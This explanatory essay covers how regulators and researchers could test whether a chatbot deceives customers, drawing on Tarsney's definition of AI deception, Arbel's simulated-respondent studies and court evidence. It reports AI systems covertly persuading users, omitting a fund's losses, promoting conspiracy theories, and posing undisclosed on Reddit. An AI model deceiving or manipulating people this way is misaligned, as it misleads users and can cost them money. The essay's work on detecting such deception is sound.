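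Asking people what they believe can also miss changes in what they do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom spent up to five minutes discussing inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. The investigator should therefore record both what customers believe and whether they invest.

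Customers' own ratings of the chatbot would be less useful. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to the model promoting a conspiracy theory rated it more informative and collaborative than those who talked to the model arguing against one.

An average can also hide a serious effect on a small group. If customers over 70 make up a tenth of the total, and the chatbot misleads 10% of them and nobody else, the average effect is only 1 percentage point. The investigator could detect the 10-point effect with about 390 older customers per version, but a general sample of that size would include only 39 older customers. She should decide in advance which groups to examine. If she tests 20 groups at the 5% level, she can expect about one false alarm even if the chatbot misleads nobody.

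The same design can test a remedy. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to see a general warning before they talked to a model that tried to change their beliefs. In one of its studies, another group also learned about the model's particular motives, which is close to the disclosure the FTC proposes.

### Who has the conversations

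The fund company has the records the investigator needs, but it also has an interest in the result. If it chose the sample, it could pick a month when the fund was rising and there was no fall to omit. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the sampling rule and having an independent auditor select the conversations.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A customer who asks about a fund may mention her salary, her divorce or an illness, and someone may still recognise her if her name is deleted. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), which draws on data held by the company Aiso, came with aggregate counts and code but not the original conversations, because privacy and consent conditions varied by source. That protects users but prevents outsiders from checking how the researchers classified the conversations. A compromise would be to let auditors read conversations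 on the company's system and take away only their counts.

An experiment also raises the question of consent. If the investigator already suspects that the current chatbot misleads people, she should hesitate to assign more customers to it. Paid volunteers investing imaginary money might read less carefully than people investing their savings, and volunteers who knew exactly what she was testing would look for it. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses comments from an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated with users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The experiment ended early after an ethical backlash.

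Costello and colleagues found that correcting participants afterwards reversed the effect of conversations that promoted conspiracy theories. Correction works for volunteers who have only formed a false belief, but it won't return money that a customer has already lost.

Companies often test different versions of a product on real users, so a regulator may learn more quickly by demanding those results. But a company that recorded only sales will not know what its customers believed.

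### Tarsney's baseline

Velez and colleagues compared their covert chatbot with an unmodified one. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that conversations with a language model shifted opinions even when the model was not explicitly instructed to persuade. If the unmodified chatbot also misleads users, the comparison measures only how much more the covert one misleads them.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) proposes a different baseline, the beliefs a person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think about it. He counts an AI-generated statement as deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from that baseline.

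Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund has lost money this year, but would say 99% after studying the price chart. If the chatbot's answer lowers her estimate to 20%, the answer is deceptive, even if every word is true. An answer can also go too far in the right direction. Suppose she thinks the fund has a 50% chance of recovering next year, but would say 60% after considering all the evidence. An answer that raises her estimate to 90% moves her from 10 points below her considered view to 30 points above it.

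This definition does not require anyone to decide what the chatbot or its developer intended, or what people ought to believe. Tarsney worries that a standard based on objectively justified beliefs would let AI systems deceive people for their own good, for example by concealing evidence of a vaccine's side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

However, a person under semi-ideal conditions may still reason badly, because Tarsney assumes only that she has seen the evidence, not that she has understood it. A committed conspiracy theorist might read all the evidence and still believe the theory. A chatbot that used accurate facts to talk her out of it would then count as deceptive. A court is unlikely to accept that result where the truth is clear.

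The proposal is more attractive for questions without an agreed answer, such as the economic policy in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could give another group the best arguments on both sides and a day to consider them. Covert argument would count as deceptive about the policy only if it moved people away from the views this group reached. Even if it moved them towards those views, it would still have deceived them about what the chatbot was doing.

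Tarsney himself thinks such tests are "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Researchers would have to compare people's initial beliefs, their beliefs after using the system, and their beliefs under approximately semi-ideal conditions, for many people and many questions. He expects testing even one model to take thousands of hours, while a company can easily produce many customised versions. For the fund, the price chart settles the disputed fact, so the comparison is unnecessary. The comparison would be most useful on contested questions, where it would also take the most work.

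He therefore suggests automating much of the work. Researchers could run careful studies about once per generation of AI and use the results to train "defensive systems", which would flag misleading statements and add missing context. He would also require AI-generated content to be labelled with the model and prompt that produced it, and he thinks companies could use records of their models' output to catch violations.

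### Simulated respondents

A cheaper method is to ask language models how people would respond. The law professor Arbel (2025) tested this in *The Generative Reasonable Person* by repeating, with language models, three published studies of how ordinary people make legal judgments. He treated each fresh session with a model as a separate participant, so that the answers in one session could not influence those in another. In many sessions, he told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education. The repeated studies produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

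In a study of negligence, people blamed someone much more for skipping a precaution that 90% of others took than for skipping one that only 10% took, while the cost of the precaution had little effect. In another study, a shop assistant lies to a shopper who is buying something mainly to earn reward points. The lie is about either what the product is or whether he will earn points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to him, but they also thought he had consented more to the purchase when that was the lie. When Arbel pooled the models' answers, they matched the direction of all these effects but not their size.

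| What changed between versions | Scale | Effect on people | Effect on models playing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution was common instead of rare | 21 points | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Precaution was cheap instead of costly | 21 points | 1.11 (not statistically significant) | 4.41 |
| Lie was about reward points instead of the product: how much it mattered | 7 points | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| Lie was about reward points instead of the product: how far he consented | 7 points | 1.04 | 0.35 |

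In the last study, a company charged a customer a $2.99 fee that it had disclosed only in small print. All eight models rated the chance that a court would enforce the fee highest, the customer's consent next, and the fee's fairness lowest, the same order as ordinary people. Five of the eight were closer overall to ordinary people than to respondents from elite law schools, though this could easily be due to chance.

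Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. He suggests that a regulator could use them to test a label such as "made from natural fruit" before paying for a full survey. This is sensible, but an actual-effect test often depends on the size of the effect. If a model doubled a true net deception rate of 7 points, as it roughly doubled the effect of common precautions, its estimate would be 14 points, well within the FTC's usual range. If it understated the effect, as it did for consent, a serious deception could look trivial.

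Models also favour majority views, according to Arbel, which is a problem when the FTC wants to know whether a significant minority has misunderstood. They can become outdated as attitudes change.

The choice of prompt creates further uncertainty. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) added verbal explanations of the ends of a scale to a model's instructions. This changed 28% of the model's simulated choices for Chile, 22% for Brazil and 21% for France, but improved agreement with real people by only 3 to 4 percentage points. An expert could quickly try dozens of prompts and report the one that best suited her client. Arbel would therefore let both parties in a lawsuit learn which model and prompts a judge had used, challenge them and propose alternatives.

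No court appears to have accepted simulated respondents as proof of what consumers believed. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) recommend using simulated respondents to decide whether and how to survey real people, not as evidence. All three work for Brattle, a consultancy whose staff design surveys for lawsuits, so they have some interest in keeping human surveys in demand, but their caution fits Arbel's results. An expert who relied on simulated respondents would also have to explain how they worked. *How unchecked AI exposes expert opinions to exclusion* (2025), a guide by the law firm Willkie, warns that American federal courts may exclude an expert's opinion if it is based on an AI analysis that the expert doesn't understand.

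Courts are considering other kinds of evidence from language models. In August 2026, authors suing over copyright in California urged a federal judge to admit an expert's tests, which used a language model to help show that an AI system had memorised their work (Mealey's, 2026). Those tests measure a system's output rather than readers' beliefs. Daily Journal's *Can generative AI meet the reasonable person standard in court?* (2025) discusses two appellate decisions in which judges used generative AI. A judge who consults a chatbot is not admitting a survey into evidence, and the parties may be unable to cross-examine anyone about the prompt.
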